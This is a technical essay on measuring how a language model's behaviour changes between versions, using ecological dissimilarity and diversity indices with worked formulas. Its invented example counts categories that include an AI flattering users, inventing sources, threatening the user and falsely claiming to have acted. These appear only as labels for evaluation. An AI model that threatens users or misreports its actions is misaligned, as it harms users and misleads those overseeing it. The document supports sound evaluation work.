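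The same replies also show how a decision about what to count can change a measure of diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of metaphors, which is the number of equally common metaphors that would have the same Shannon index:

effective number = exp(H′)

The effective number of metaphors was 6.23 over all 1,229 labels, but 132 replies offered a menu of metaphors for the user to choose from. Excluding these replies, and one other that made no clear statement about time, lowered the effective number to 1.86. "River" appeared in 85.1% of the remaining 617 replies. Of the 37 metaphors, 26 occurred only in menus, and only five of the fifteen models wrote menus.

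If an update led a model to offer a menu of metaphors instead of just one, its metaphors would seem far more varied, even if its favourite stayed the same. The change is real and users would notice it, but it is a change in format. Recording whether a reply offers a menu separately from which metaphor comes first would distinguish a new format from a new preference.

Even with automatic grouping, someone has to choose how fine the categories should be. Schaeffer and colleagues also grouped the time metaphors by their embeddings, and three standard methods found 31, 14 and 11 groups in the same 750 replies. The settings mattered as much as the method. With one method, raising the minimum group size from 5 replies to 50 lowered the median number of groups across the twelve topics from 32.5 to 4.

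Agreement between labellers does not show that the categories are the right size. A second instance of the labelling model read 100 of the replies without seeing the list of labels, and it agreed with the first on whether "river" was present in all 100. Labellers could agree just as well on a coarser list that counted oceans and tides as rivers.

For the Bray–Curtis index, the effect of merging categories follows from the formula. On proportions, the index is

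BC = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of category i in the old and new versions. It is 0 if all the shares are the same and 1 if the versions have no category in common. Merging categories 1 and 2 replaces two terms of the sum with one, which cannot be larger than the two together:

|(p₁ + p₂) − (q₁ + q₂)| ≤ |p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂|

Merging two categories therefore lowers Bray–Curtis if their counts moved in opposite directions, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In the invented table, "complies" and "complies with a caveat" each fall by 60 replies. Merged, they fall by 120, so the index doesn't change. If the evaluator instead merges "complies with a caveat" and "refuses" into a category of cautious replies, a fall of 60 and a rise of 70 become a rise of 10, which lowers the index by ½ × (0.130 − 0.010) = 0.06.

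Merging everything into one category would give a Bray–Curtis dissimilarity of 0 for any update. Treating every distinct wording as its own category would give a value near 1 for long replies, even if nothing had changed. Incidence indices, which use only whether a category occurs, can rise or fall when categories are merged. Suppose the old version shows three behaviours and the new one shows two of them. Merging the two shared behaviours raises the fraction that is not shared from one in three to one in two.

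Fine labels are the better starting point, because an evaluator can merge them later but can't split a coarse label without rereading the replies. If the evaluator decides in advance which labels to merge and reports the index before and after merging, readers can see how much the result depends on the categories.

### Label errors

If 1.5% of labels are wrong, about 15 of every 1,000 replies are in the wrong category. This hardly affects a category with 700 replies, but the invented table would have about 30 wrong labels across both versions, and its four rarest categories contain only 20 replies altogether. One joke mislabelled as a threat is enough to make the table include a behaviour that never occurred, and an incidence index gives that single reply as much weight as a category with hundreds.

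*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same problem in content moderation. If 0.1% of items break the rules and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, about half of the flagged items are false alarms.

A sample labelled by people can help to correct the rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use it to estimate the labeller's sensitivity q₁, the share of true cases it finds, and its specificity q₀, the share of other replies it correctly leaves out. If the labeller reports a share p̂, the corrected estimate is

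θ̂ = (p̂ + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose the labeller finds 90% of threats but also labels 0.3% of harmless replies as threats. The corrected rate for the four threats in the invented table is then (0.004 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.997 + 0.9 − 1), or about 0.0011, roughly one reply in 1,000. However, a labeller with this error rate would on average also mislabel three of the old version's harmless replies as threats, and would mislabel none only about 5% of the time. The old version's count of zero is therefore some evidence that the labeller is more accurate than this.

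Lee and colleagues calculate that the correction needs about 200 human labels to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 percentage points, if the labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% and assigns 30% of replies to the category. People may also disagree about the right label, especially if the definition is vague. When Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had three models judge whether replies followed OpenAI's published rules, agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models typically disagreed because they interpreted the rules differently, so definitions need examples of borderline cases.

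Errors that affect both versions equally tend to hide change. In a two-category table, they multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1, so with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98%, a rise of 7 percentage points in refusals would appear as about 6.5. With more categories, such errors act much as merging categories does and never raise the underlying Bray–Curtis value, although they can still add random differences in a small sample.

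Errors that affect one version more than the other can make behaviour appear to change when it hasn't, as the repeated prompts in Ferrara's study nearly did. Ferrara also compared the judges with a person on 80 answers. Claude's endorsement rate of 14.1% was close to the person's 14.8%, but Claude counted 76% of answers as rejecting the stereotype, while the person counted 47%. Ferrara therefore reports only differences between versions under the same judge. This works if the judge is equally lenient with every version, but about 16 checked answers per version were too few to confirm that.

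The simplest safeguard for rare behaviours is to read every reply that the labeller puts in a rare category. In the invented table there are only 20, and reading them would reveal any replies wrongly labelled as threats. It would not reveal threats that the labeller missed, so the evaluator also needs to read a random sample of the other replies from both versions. Even if 300 such replies from one version contained no missed threats, up to about 1% of that version's other replies could still contain one, or about 10 in 1,000, which is more than the four threats in the table.

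## Choosing between abundance and incidence indices

An index can reduce a table of behaviour counts to a single number. Abundance indices use how often each behaviour occurs, while incidence indices use only whether it occurs. The choice makes a large difference in the invented example, where four common indices, all on a scale from 0 to 1, give values from 0.015 to 0.375 for the change between the two versions.

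| Behaviour category | Old version | New version | Difference | Occurs in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 700 | 640 | 60 | Both |
| Complies with a caveat | 180 | 120 | 60 | Both |
| Refuses | 80 | 150 | 70 | Both |
| Asks a question | 30 | 80 | 50 | Both |
| Flatters | 8 | 0 | 8 | Old only |
| Invents a source | 2 | 5 | 3 | Both |
| Threatens the user | 0 | 4 | 4 | New only |
| Falsely claims to have acted | 0 | 1 | 1 | New only |
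| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 256 | |

### Four common indices

The Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is the sum of the differences divided by the total number of replies. With xᵢ and yᵢ for the old and new counts of category i,

BC = Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ| / Σ (xᵢ + yᵢ) = 256 / 2,000 = 0.128

This means that 12.8% of the new version's replies would need a different label for its column to match the old one.

With equal samples, this formula gives the same result as half the summed differences in shares, but with unequal samples the two can differ. If two versions had identical shares but the evaluator collected 1,000 replies from one and 500 from the other, the formula for counts would give 500/1,500, or 0.33, and the formula for shares would give 0. The formula for shares is therefore safer for comparing versions. Legendre and De Cáceres treat the two as separate indices, calling the one for counts the percentage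 difference and the one for shares Whittaker's index of association. They add that J. Roger Bray and John Curtis used Whittaker's index in their 1957 paper, so "Bray–Curtis" is historically a better name for the formula for shares.

The Jaccard and Sørensen dissimilarities need only the last column of the table. Five categories occur in both versions (a = 5), one occurs only in the old version (b = 1), and two occur only in the new one (c = 2):

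Jaccard = (b + c) / (a + b + c) = 3/8 = 0.375

Sørensen = (b + c) / (2a + b + c) = 3/13 = 0.231

Neither formula uses categories that both versions lack. Sørensen counts each shared category twice, once for each version, so it is lower than Jaccard unless the versions share everything or nothing. Jaccard = 2 × Sørensen / (1 + Sørensen), so the two always rank updates in the same order.

*Shopping for Ecological Indices?* (2022) compared 12 incidence measures on invented communities whose overlap varied in steps, and found that Sørensen responds linearly to overlap and Jaccard does not. For example, if each version shows ten behaviours and one is replaced, Sørensen dissimilarity is 0.10 and Jaccard dissimilarity is 0.18. If five are replaced, the values are 0.50 and 0.67. Each replacement adds 0.10 to Sørensen, but the first adds 0.18 to Jaccard and the last only 0.05. Sørensen is therefore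 easier to interpret when an evaluator follows a model over several updates.

The Morisita–Horn dissimilarity gives the most weight to common behaviours. Let pᵢ be the shares in the old version and rᵢ those in the new one:

MH = 1 − 2 Σ pᵢrᵢ / (Σ pᵢ² + Σ rᵢ²)

The three sums are

Σ pᵢ² = 0.4900 + 0.0324 + 0.0064 + 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.5298

Σ rᵢ² = 0.4096 + 0.0144 + 0.0225 + 0.0064 = 0.4529

Σ pᵢrᵢ = 0.4480 + 0.0216 + 0.0120 + 0.0024 = 0.4840

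where the remaining terms are too small to affect the fourth decimal place. The result is 1 − 0.9680/0.9827, or about 0.015.

These sums are also the probabilities that two randomly chosen replies have the same label. The probability is 49.1% for two replies from the same version, averaged over the two versions, and 48.4% for one reply from each version. The two figures are close because most matches are between replies that simply comply. An evaluator who reported only Morisita–Horn would call this update negligible, although refusals nearly doubled.

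### Beta diversity from Hill numbers

Ecologists can adjust the weight of rare species with a single parameter. The Hill number of order q is an effective number of categories:

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

If all categories are equally common, the Hill number equals the number of categories, whatever the order q. Otherwise it falls as q rises, because rare categories count for less. At q = 0 it counts every category that occurs. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but its limit there is exp(H′), the exponential of Shannon's index. At q = 2 it is 1/Σ pᵢ², the reciprocal of the probability that two items drawn at random with replacement belong to the same category.

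*BeDivFuzz* (2022) uses Hill numbers to measure how varied a program's behaviour is during fuzzing, a form of software testing in which another program generates many test inputs. It notes that people typically report orders 0, 1 and 2.

To get beta diversity, the evaluator calculates gamma from the pooled shares, mᵢ = (pᵢ + rᵢ)/2, and alpha from an average over the two versions:

γ_q = (Σ mᵢ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

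α_q = [½ (Σ pᵢ^q + Σ rᵢ^q)]^(1/(1 − q))

β_q = γ_q / α_q

The average used in alpha comes from Jost (2007), *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components*. Jost requires that alpha times beta equal gamma, and derives the form of alpha from the case where the communities share no species.

For two versions, Whittaker's ratio cannot exceed 2, and beta has the same limit at the other orders. Beta reaches this limit when the versions share no category. Every pooled share is then half of one version's share, so the sum inside gamma is (½)^q × (Σ pᵢ^q + Σ rᵢ^q), which is 2^(1 − q) times the sum inside alpha. Raising 2^(1 − q) to the power 1/(1 − q) gives a beta of 2 at every order. If the two versions have identical shares, gamma equals alpha and beta is 1.

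For the invented example, the values are as follows.

| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 6 | 2.501 | 1.888 |
| New version | 7 | 2.951 | 2.208 |
| Alpha | 6.5 | 2.717 | 2.035 |
| Gamma | 8 | 2.771 | 2.051 |
| Beta | 1.231 | 1.020 | 1.008 |

On a scale from no change (0%) to complete replacement (100%), the update scores 23% at order 0 and less than 1% at order 2. Both figures are correct, but they differ because order 0 compares which behaviours occur in each version, while order 2 mainly compares the behaviours a user will meet most often. Three of the eight behaviours occur in only one version, and together they make up 13 of the 2,000 replies.

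Two of the four common indices turn out to be points on this scale. Subtracting 1 from beta at order 0 gives the Sørensen dissimilarity, 0.231, because

β₀ − 1 = 2(a + b + c)/(2a + b + c) − 1 = (b + c)/(2a + b + c)

At order 2, beta equals 2/(2 − MH), where MH is the Morisita–Horn index, so each can be calculated from the other. An evaluator who reports beta at both orders therefore doesn't need to report Sørensen or Morisita–Horn.

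### Why a profile says more than one figure

*Functional zoning of biodiversity profiles* (2023) describes how ecologists draw a diversity profile by plotting the Hill number against q. The higher q is, the less sensitive the Hill number is to rare species. An evaluator can plot beta against q in the same way. If beta falls steeply as q rises, as in the invented example, the change is mostly in rare behaviours.

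A second invented update shows why one order isn't enough. The new version keeps all six of the old version's behaviours and adds none, but compliance falls from 700 replies to 400 and refusal rises from 80 to 380.

| | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First update (some new and lost behaviours) | 1.231 | 1.020 | 1.008 |
| Second update (many more refusals) | 1.000 | 1.077 | 1.116 |

At order 0 the second update appears to have changed nothing, but at orders 1 and 2 it is clearly the larger change. Which update changed the model more therefore depends on how much weight rare behaviours are given. If one curve lay above the other at every order, the answer would be the same for any weighting.

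The curve can also rise again at high orders. As q grows without limit, only the most common category counts. In the first update, beta climbs from its lowest point, about 1.004, towards 0.70/0.67, or 1.045. That value reflects little more than the drop in simple compliance. Orders 0, 1 and 2 are enough for most comparisons.

### Links to measures used in machine learning

Some of these indices are familiar to machine-learning researchers under other names. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of outcomes. On shares, this is the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity:

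max over A of |Σ_A rᵢ − Σ_A pᵢ| = ½ Σ |pᵢ − rᵢ|

To see why, let A contain every category whose share rose. Adding a category whose share fell, or removing one whose share rose, would make the difference smaller, so no set gives a larger rise. Each version's shares sum to 1, so the total rise equals the total fall, and each is half the sum of the absolute differences. In the invented example, refusals, questions, invented sources, threats and false claims rose by 70 + 50 + 3 + 4 + 1 = 128 replies, and the other three categories fell by 60 + 60 + 8 = 128.

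Total variation also measures how easily the versions can be told apart. Suppose someone picks a version by tossing a coin, draws one of its replies and shows an observer only the label. The observer does best by guessing the version in which that label is more common, and is right with probability (1 + BC)/2. Here that is 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing without the label.

Beta at order 1 corresponds to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the Shannon index of the pooled distribution minus the average index of the two separate ones:

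JS = H′(m) − ½ [H′(p) + H′(r)]

The Hill number of order 1 is exp(H′), so with equal weights for the two versions

β₁ = exp(H′(m)) / exp(½ [H′(p) + H′(r)]) = exp(JS)

In the example, H′ is 1.0192 for the pooled replies, 0.9166 for the old version and 1.0822 for the new one. The mean of the two versions is 0.9994, so the divergence is 1.0192 − 0.9994 = 0.0198, and its exponential, beta, is 1.020. The divergence is at most ln 2, which corresponds to a beta of 2. Many programs calculate the divergence with base-2 logarithms, which gives 0.029 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an evaluator has to state the base.

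If the only two categories are "refuses" and "does not refuse", the Bray–Curtis dissimilarity is the difference in refusal rates between the two versions, in this case 15% − 8% = 7 percentage points, or 0.07. Any rise in one category's share is an equal fall in the other's, so half the sum of the two differences equals the difference in refusal rates.

An evaluator who uses total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore learns nothing new by switching to Bray–Curtis or to beta at order 1, except that beta puts Jensen–Shannon divergence on a more intuitive scale. Hill numbers also have a counterpart in information theory. Pasarkar and Dieng (2024), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, define them as exponentials of the Rényi entropies, a family that includes Shannon entropy. Ecologists add the habit of checking presence separately from frequency and of deliberately varying the weight of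 rare categories. They also have long experience with species that a survey missed.

### How much should a rare behaviour count?

The four threats are the most alarming entries in the table. They account for only ½ × 0.004 = 0.002 of the Bray–Curtis value of 0.128, so an evaluator who saw only that value would have no reason to suspect the threats existed. Jaccard and Sørensen count them as one of three differences.

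Other indices lie between these extremes. The Hellinger distance, which statisticians and ecologists both use, compares the square roots of the shares:

Hellinger = √ Σ (√pᵢ − √rᵢ)²

Taking the square root enlarges small shares by a much greater factor than large ones, so a rise from 0% to 0.4% counts for more than a fall from 70% to 64%.

| Index | Value | Highest possible value | Threats' part of the total difference |
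|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 0.375 | 1 | 33% |
| Sørensen | 0.231 | 1 | 33% |
| Hellinger | 0.210 | 1.414 | 9% (of the squared distance) |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.020 | 0.693 | 7% |
| Bray–Curtis | 0.128 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Morisita–Horn | 0.015 | 1 | 0.1% |

An incidence index is also sensitive to label errors because it gives rare behaviours a high weight. If the single reply labelled as a false claim had simply complied, correcting its label would lower Jaccard from 0.375 to 0.286 (2/7), but Bray–Curtis only from 0.128 to 0.127. Chance can have the same effect, because a behaviour with a true rate of one in 1,000 will be missing from about 37% of samples of 1,000 replies.

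Incidence indices also give a threat no more weight than any other rare category. If the new version had begun four replies with a limerick instead of threatening the user, Jaccard would be the same. Its sensitivity to rare behaviours helps detect new ones, but someone still has to examine what they are.

For most evaluations, an abundance index is the better main figure, because it measures a change in what users experience and a single reply barely affects it. An incidence index works better as a warning. Its value matters less than the list of behaviours behind it, in this example flattery, threats and false claims.

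### Counting the prompts on which a behaviour occurs

As a compromise, an evaluator can count the prompts on which each behaviour occurs at least once. Suppose each version's 1,000 replies consist of five replies to each of 200 prompts. The table below adds invented prompt counts to the example.

| Behaviour category | Prompts, old version | Prompts, new version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | 170 | 160 | 10 |
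| Complies with a caveat | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Refuses | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Asks a question | 20 | 45 | 25 |
| Flatters | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Invents a source | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Threatens the user | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Falsely claims to have acted | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 318 | 328 | 92 |

The totals exceed 200 because one prompt can produce several behaviours. The Bray–Curtis formula for counts gives 92/646, or 0.142. Threats now account for 3 of the 92 differences, about twice their share when replies are counted, while simple compliance accounts for 11% instead of 23%. Compliance's share falls because a prompt counts once whether the model complies with it once or five times.

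Prompt counts also show how widespread a behaviour is. Four threats in reply to one strange prompt look the same as four threats in reply to four ordinary prompts in both the table of replies and a table of presences, but their prompt counts would be 1 and 4. The second case is more worrying because the behaviour doesn't depend on a single unusual question.

The method works only if both versions give the same number of replies to every prompt. A version that refuses a prompt 5% of the time has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of refusing at least once in five replies, but a 92% chance in 50 replies. With many replies per prompt, almost every possible behaviour occurs at least once on almost every prompt, so the counts lose most of their information about frequency. Five replies are few enough to avoid this for most behaviours.

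### What ecologists found when they compared indices

Legendre and De Cáceres checked 16 indices for 14 properties to see which were suitable for measuring beta diversity. They consider nine of the properties essential. For example, an index must be highest for sites with no species in common, must not fall when one site gains species that the other lacks, must not depend on the unit of measurement, and must have a fixed maximum.

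Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two lists of counts lacks several of these properties. In one of their examples, two sites contain the same two species, with 3 and 7 individuals at one site and 7 and 3 at the other, so the distance is √(4² + 4²), or 5.7. Two other sites have ten species each, with one individual per species and no species in common, so the distance is √20, or 4.5. Complete replacement therefore produces a smaller distance than a shift between two shared species. An evaluator who applied Euclidean distance to raw counts of replies could misjudge a model update in the same way.

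Eleven of the 16 indices have all nine essential properties. They include both forms of Bray–Curtis, the Hellinger distance, and versions of Jaccard and Sørensen that use abundances and correct for unseen species. The five unsuitable indices include the chi-square distance, which gives rare species extra weight but is not always highest for sites with no species in common. Morisita–Horn was not among the 16. The remaining five properties matter only for some purposes, such as mapping sites by similarity. Legendre and De Cáceres stress that no index is right for every study.

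The choice among the 11 indices may not matter much for some questions. For fish counts from 29 sites along the Doubs River, on the border of France and Switzerland, the researchers used each index to calculate how unusual each site was. The 11 resulting rankings had an average correlation of 0.905. But all 11 indices used abundances, so the high correlation doesn't show whether indices based on presence alone would have given similar rankings.

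Buonaiuto, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Using Plant Invasions to Compare Occurrence‐ and Abundance‐Based Calculations of Biotic Homogenisation*, tested this with vegetation surveys from across the United States. They matched 20,900 plots that non-native plants had invaded with uninvaded plots in similar environments. They then checked whether pairs of invaded plots were more alike than the matching pairs of uninvaded plots, once with the Sørensen index and once with the Horn index, an abundance index based on Hill numbers of order 1.

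The Sørensen and Horn indices gave the same direction of difference in 77.2% of 809,299 comparisons. In the other 22.8%, the invaded plots were more alike by one index and less alike by the other. Neither index was strongly biased, as invaded plots were more similar in 55.6% of comparisons by Sørensen and 51.9% by Horn. The indices gave opposite directions more often where both differences were small, so a large change will usually have the same direction by either index.

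The researchers looked for the cause in North American deserts, where cheatgrass is a common invader. When cheatgrass covered much of the ground in both plots, the plots tended to score as more alike on the abundance index. In the Sørensen index, cheatgrass counted as only one shared species, so the many scarce native plants that differed between the plots could outweigh it. The two indices were most likely to contradict each other in this way when the plots were far apart, because distant plots have fewer native species in common.

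Two versions of a chatbot resemble two plots full of cheatgrass, because compliance dominates both versions and most behaviours found in only one of them are rare. An evaluator should expect abundance and incidence indices to sometimes diverge. The 22.8% figure comes from comparing pairs of plots and doesn't carry over to language models, where how often the two kinds of index would rank two updates differently depends on the models, the prompts and the categories.

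Buonaiuto and colleagues recommend using both kinds of index where the data allow it, because a disagreement between them is informative. If only the abundance index changes, common species have become more or less dominant. If only the incidence index changes, rare species may be disappearing or new ones arriving. For a model, the first pattern would be a reason to check the rates of refusal and other common behaviours, and the second would be a reason to read the rare replies.

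### Similar categories

All the indices described so far treat any two categories as completely different, so a move from "complies" to "complies with a caveat" counts as much as a move from "complies" to "threatens the user". Giving each pair of categories a similarity between 0 and 1 lets an index count the first move as smaller. Merging similar categories is another remedy, but it treats them as identical.

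Tom Leinster and Christina Cobbold built such similarities into the Hill numbers. Let Zᵢⱼ be the similarity of categories i and j, with 1 for identical ones. For each category, the method first calculates how common replies like it are:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The diversity of order q is then

D_q = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q − 1))^(1/(1 − q))

If different categories have no similarity, (Zp)ᵢ equals pᵢ and the formula gives the ordinary Hill number. If two categories have a similarity of 1 to each other and the same similarity as each other to every other category, merging them does not change the result.

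At order 2 the formula is closely related to the quadratic entropy of the statistician C. R. Rao, which is the average difference between two replies drawn at random:

Q = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the difference between categories i and j. If dᵢⱼ = 1 for every pair of different categories, Q is Simpson's index. If dᵢⱼ = 1 − Zᵢⱼ, the Leinster–Cobbold diversity of order 2 is 1/(1 − Q).

In the invented example, an evaluator might decide that caveats and refusals are both cautious replies and give them a similarity of 0.5. At order 2, counting similar labels as half a match raises the average chance of a match within a version from 0.4914 to 0.5076, and the chance for the pooled replies from 0.4877 to 0.5049. Beta, the first chance divided by the second, falls from 1.0075 to 1.0052. The measured change, beta minus 1, shrinks by nearly a third because caveats fell while refusals rose, and the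 formula now counts the two as partly the same kind of reply.

*How to partition diversity* (Reeve, Leinster and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to beta diversity. It compares each community's shares with the pooled shares, which gives every community its own value, and then averages these values instead of dividing gamma by alpha. Without any similarities between categories, this beta for the invented example is 1.003 at order 0, 1.020 at order 1 and 1.037 at order 2, while the ratio of gamma to alpha is 1.231, 1.020 and 1.008. The two definitions agree at order 1, but the averaged beta rises with the order while the ratio falls. The averaged beta rises because higher orders give more weight to categories whose shares differ greatly in relative terms, which are often rare. A report of "beta diversity of order 2" is therefore ambiguous without its formula.

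Pasarkar and Dieng calculate Hill numbers without categories, using the similarity of every pair of items in a collection. They arrange the similarities in a square table, divide each entry by the number of items, and use the table's eigenvalues (numbers that summarise its structure) in place of the categories' shares. If all items in a category are identical and different categories have nothing in common, the eigenvalues equal the shares.

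One of their tests used a collection of four kinds of coloured shape, one of them very rare. The score of order 1 was about 3, as if the rare kind weren't there, while scores with an order below 1 reflected it. They recommend orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for judging the variety of generated images, and an infinite order for finding near-copies. An evaluator could get a beta value without labelling anything by scoring each version's replies and the pooled replies. But the result would depend entirely on how the program measures similarity, and it wouldn't show which behaviour had changed.

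An evaluator needs to justify the similarities between replies. An evaluator can calculate them from embeddings, but meaning is only one basis for comparing texts. A polite refusal and a polite threat may share most of their words but are very different for a user who receives one.

### Severity weights

An evaluator may want threats to count for more because they are worse. One way is to multiply each category's terms in Bray–Curtis by a weight wᵢ:

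BC_w = Σ wᵢ |pᵢ − rᵢ| / Σ wᵢ (pᵢ + rᵢ)

The denominator keeps the index between 0 and 1. If every weight is 1, the index is the ordinary Bray–Curtis dissimilarity. The table shows what happens in the invented example if only the weight for threats changes.

| Weight for threats | Weighted Bray–Curtis | Threats' part of the total difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.128 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 0.143 | 14% |
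| 100 | 0.272 | 61% |

We can't tell which row is right by counting replies, because the weight expresses how many unnecessary refusals are as bad as one threat, and people can reasonably disagree about that. A company that runs a helpline for teenagers might choose a much higher weight than one that sells a tool for writing database code. Setting every weight to 1 is also a value judgement, since it implies that a threat is no worse than a caveat.

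The weighted index still has no direction. If the old version had made the four threats and the new one none, it would be just as high, although the update would have removed a serious fault. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model has become more harmful needs the weighted rates themselves:

change in harm = Σ hᵢ (rᵢ − pᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the harm of one reply in category i, which can be zero for harmless behaviour. This sum is positive if the update increased overall harm and negative if it reduced it, but an increase in one kind of harm can cancel out a decrease in another.

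As with the categories, an evaluator should choose severity weights before seeing the results. Publishing the unweighted index and the raw counts also helps, because readers who would weight a threat differently can then calculate their own figure.

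## Behaviours that neither version showed

The table of counts in the running example lists only behaviours that at least one version showed. An evaluator who works from a checklist usually has many more categories, most with a count of zero for both versions. Ecologists call such a pair of zeros a double zero or joint absence, and most of their indices are unaffected by it.

Two sites can lack a species for opposite reasons. Legendre and De Cáceres use pH as an example. If a species lives at both sites, both have a pH that it tolerates, so they are alike to some extent. If it lives at only one, the sites differ. If it lives at neither, the pH may be too high at both, or too low at one and too high at the other. Field, Clarke and Warwick (1982), in *A Practical Strategy for Analysing Multispecies Distribution Patterns*, object that counting joint absences means calling an estuary and the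 deep ocean floor similar because neither has the species of the outer continental shelf.

Two versions of a language model can also lack the same behaviour for different reasons. For example, neither version might ever recommend a drug dose, one because it refuses all medical questions and the other because it always asks for the patient's weight first.

### Three sites and a misleading distance

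Ecology courses often introduce the problem with a small table, such as this one from *Types of distance coefficients*, a course text from QCBS, a biodiversity research centre in Quebec.

| | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Site 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Site 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Sites 1 and 2 have the same two species, while sites 2 and 3 have none in common. The Euclidean distances are

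sites 1 and 2: √(0² + 3² + 7²) = 7.62

sites 2 and 3: √(1² + 1² + 1²) = 1.73

As in the earlier example with two and ten species, Euclidean distance puts the sites with no shared species, sites 2 and 3, closer together. Euclidean distance adds up differences in counts, and these sites have too few individuals for their counts to differ by much. QCBS attributes the short distance to double zeros, but sites 2 and 3 have none, since each species lives at one of them.

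The example shows that a species equally common at two sites does not reduce the distance between them. A species with five individuals at both sites adds (5 − 5)² = 0 to the sum, exactly as a species absent from both does. Legendre and De Cáceres require that an index stay the same when a species absent from both sites (a double zero) is added to the table, and fall when a species equally common at both is added. Euclidean distance on raw counts meets only the first condition.

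Chord distance meets both requirements. It first divides each site's counts by the square root of the sum of their squares, which removes the effect of the totals, and then takes the Euclidean distance. Sites 1 and 2 are 0.32 apart, and sites 2 and 3 are 1.41 apart, the highest possible value.

### How a long checklist hides a change

Some indices do count double zeros as agreement. The simplest is the simple matching coefficient, which gives the share of categories on which two sites agree. With a, b and c as before, and e for the number of double zeros, the dissimilarity is

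simple matching = (b + c) / (a + b + c + e)

The two versions in the running example share five behaviours and differ in three. Suppose the evaluator had used a checklist of 100 behaviours, 92 of which neither version showed. Simple matching gives 3/100, while Jaccard leaves out the 92 and stays at 3/8.

| Behaviours on the checklist | Double zeros | Simple matching | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
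| 20 | 12 | 0.150 | 0.375 |
| 100 | 92 | 0.030 | 0.375 |
| 1,000 | 992 | 0.003 | 0.375 |

Anyone can make an update look safe by padding the checklist with behaviours that no model would show. If the new version had replaced all six of the old version's behaviours with six others, simple matching on the list of 100 would still give a difference of only 0.12.

A safety team can pad the list unintentionally. If it adds checks every month for behaviours that neither version shows, the index will fall from release to release, even if each release changes as much as the last. A summary such as "97% of behaviours unchanged" has the same weakness, because it is simple matching expressed as a percentage. Any average over the whole list has it too. In the running example, the counts change by an average of 32 replies per behaviour on the list of eight, but by only 2.6 on the list of 100.

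If an evaluator tries to prevent padding by listing only behaviours that some version has shown, a later release can change an earlier result. *An extension of presence/absence coefficients to abundance data* (Tamás, Podani and Csontos, 2001) points out the same problem for surveys that add a new site. If a third version shows four new behaviours, the list grows from 8 to 12, and simple matching between the first two versions rises from 0.375 to 0.583.

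Tamás and colleagues nevertheless see a use for joint absences and extend the idea to counts. They treat the highest count of each species anywhere in the study as its potential, and the amount by which both sites fall short of it as a joint absence. If a species has 8 individuals at one site, 12 at another and at most 32 anywhere, the two sites share 8, differ by 4 and jointly lack 20. In their examples, such indices were most informative where sites differed little and changed over time, as is also true of most model updates. The results depend on which other sites or versions are in the study.

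### Comparing joint absences with chance

Keil (2019), in *Z-scores unite pairwise indices of ecological similarity and association for binary data*, makes a stronger case for joint absences. Keil simulated where pairs of species live, with a known tendency to attract or avoid each other, and calculated 74 published indices as well as the four counts a, b, c and e on their own. Each result was then converted to a Z-score:

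Z = (observed value − value expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

Keil shuffled each species' locations 400 times to find the values expected by chance. Using Z-scores raised the median correlation between the published indices and the true association from 0.69 to 0.79. For the four single counts, the median rose from 0.41 to 0.79, and the number of joint absences did as well as the other three.

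The running example shows why. The old version shows six behaviours and the new one seven, so on a list of 100

e = 100 − 6 − 7 + a = 87 + a

With these totals fixed, every extra shared behaviour means one extra double zero, so the two counts carry the same information. If each version's behaviours were drawn at random from the list, the versions would share 0.42 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.61. They share five, which gives a Z-score of 7.5. The expected number of double zeros is 87.42 and the actual number is 92, which gives the same Z-score.

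But Z-scores don't solve the problem of padding, because a longer list still makes the versions look more alike. On a list of 20 behaviours, they would share 2.1 by chance, and the Z-score would be only 2.9. Keil acknowledges that using the method for beta diversity requires a reasonable assumption about how many species could occur, and that the simulations tested associations between species rather than similarity between sites. It is also unrealistic to assume that a chatbot's behaviours are picked at random. Almost every usable version complies with some requests and refuses others, so a high Z-score is unsurprising.

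### When an absence is informative

Ecologists do use joint absences when they have reason to think the absences share a cause. *Navigating the multiple meanings of β diversity* (Anderson, Crist and colleagues, 2011) suggests that joint absences can matter in studies of predation, invasions or environmental damage, where the question is whether species have disappeared.

Anderson and colleagues asked whether ten survey lines across an Indonesian coral reef differed more from one another after the reef bleached during the El Niño of 1982–83. Researchers had recorded 75 coral species along the lines in each of several years. The lines differed more in 1983 than in 1981 by Jaccard and Bray–Curtis, but less by simple matching and Euclidean distance. The few surviving corals varied from line to line, but the lines had become alike in how much they had lost.

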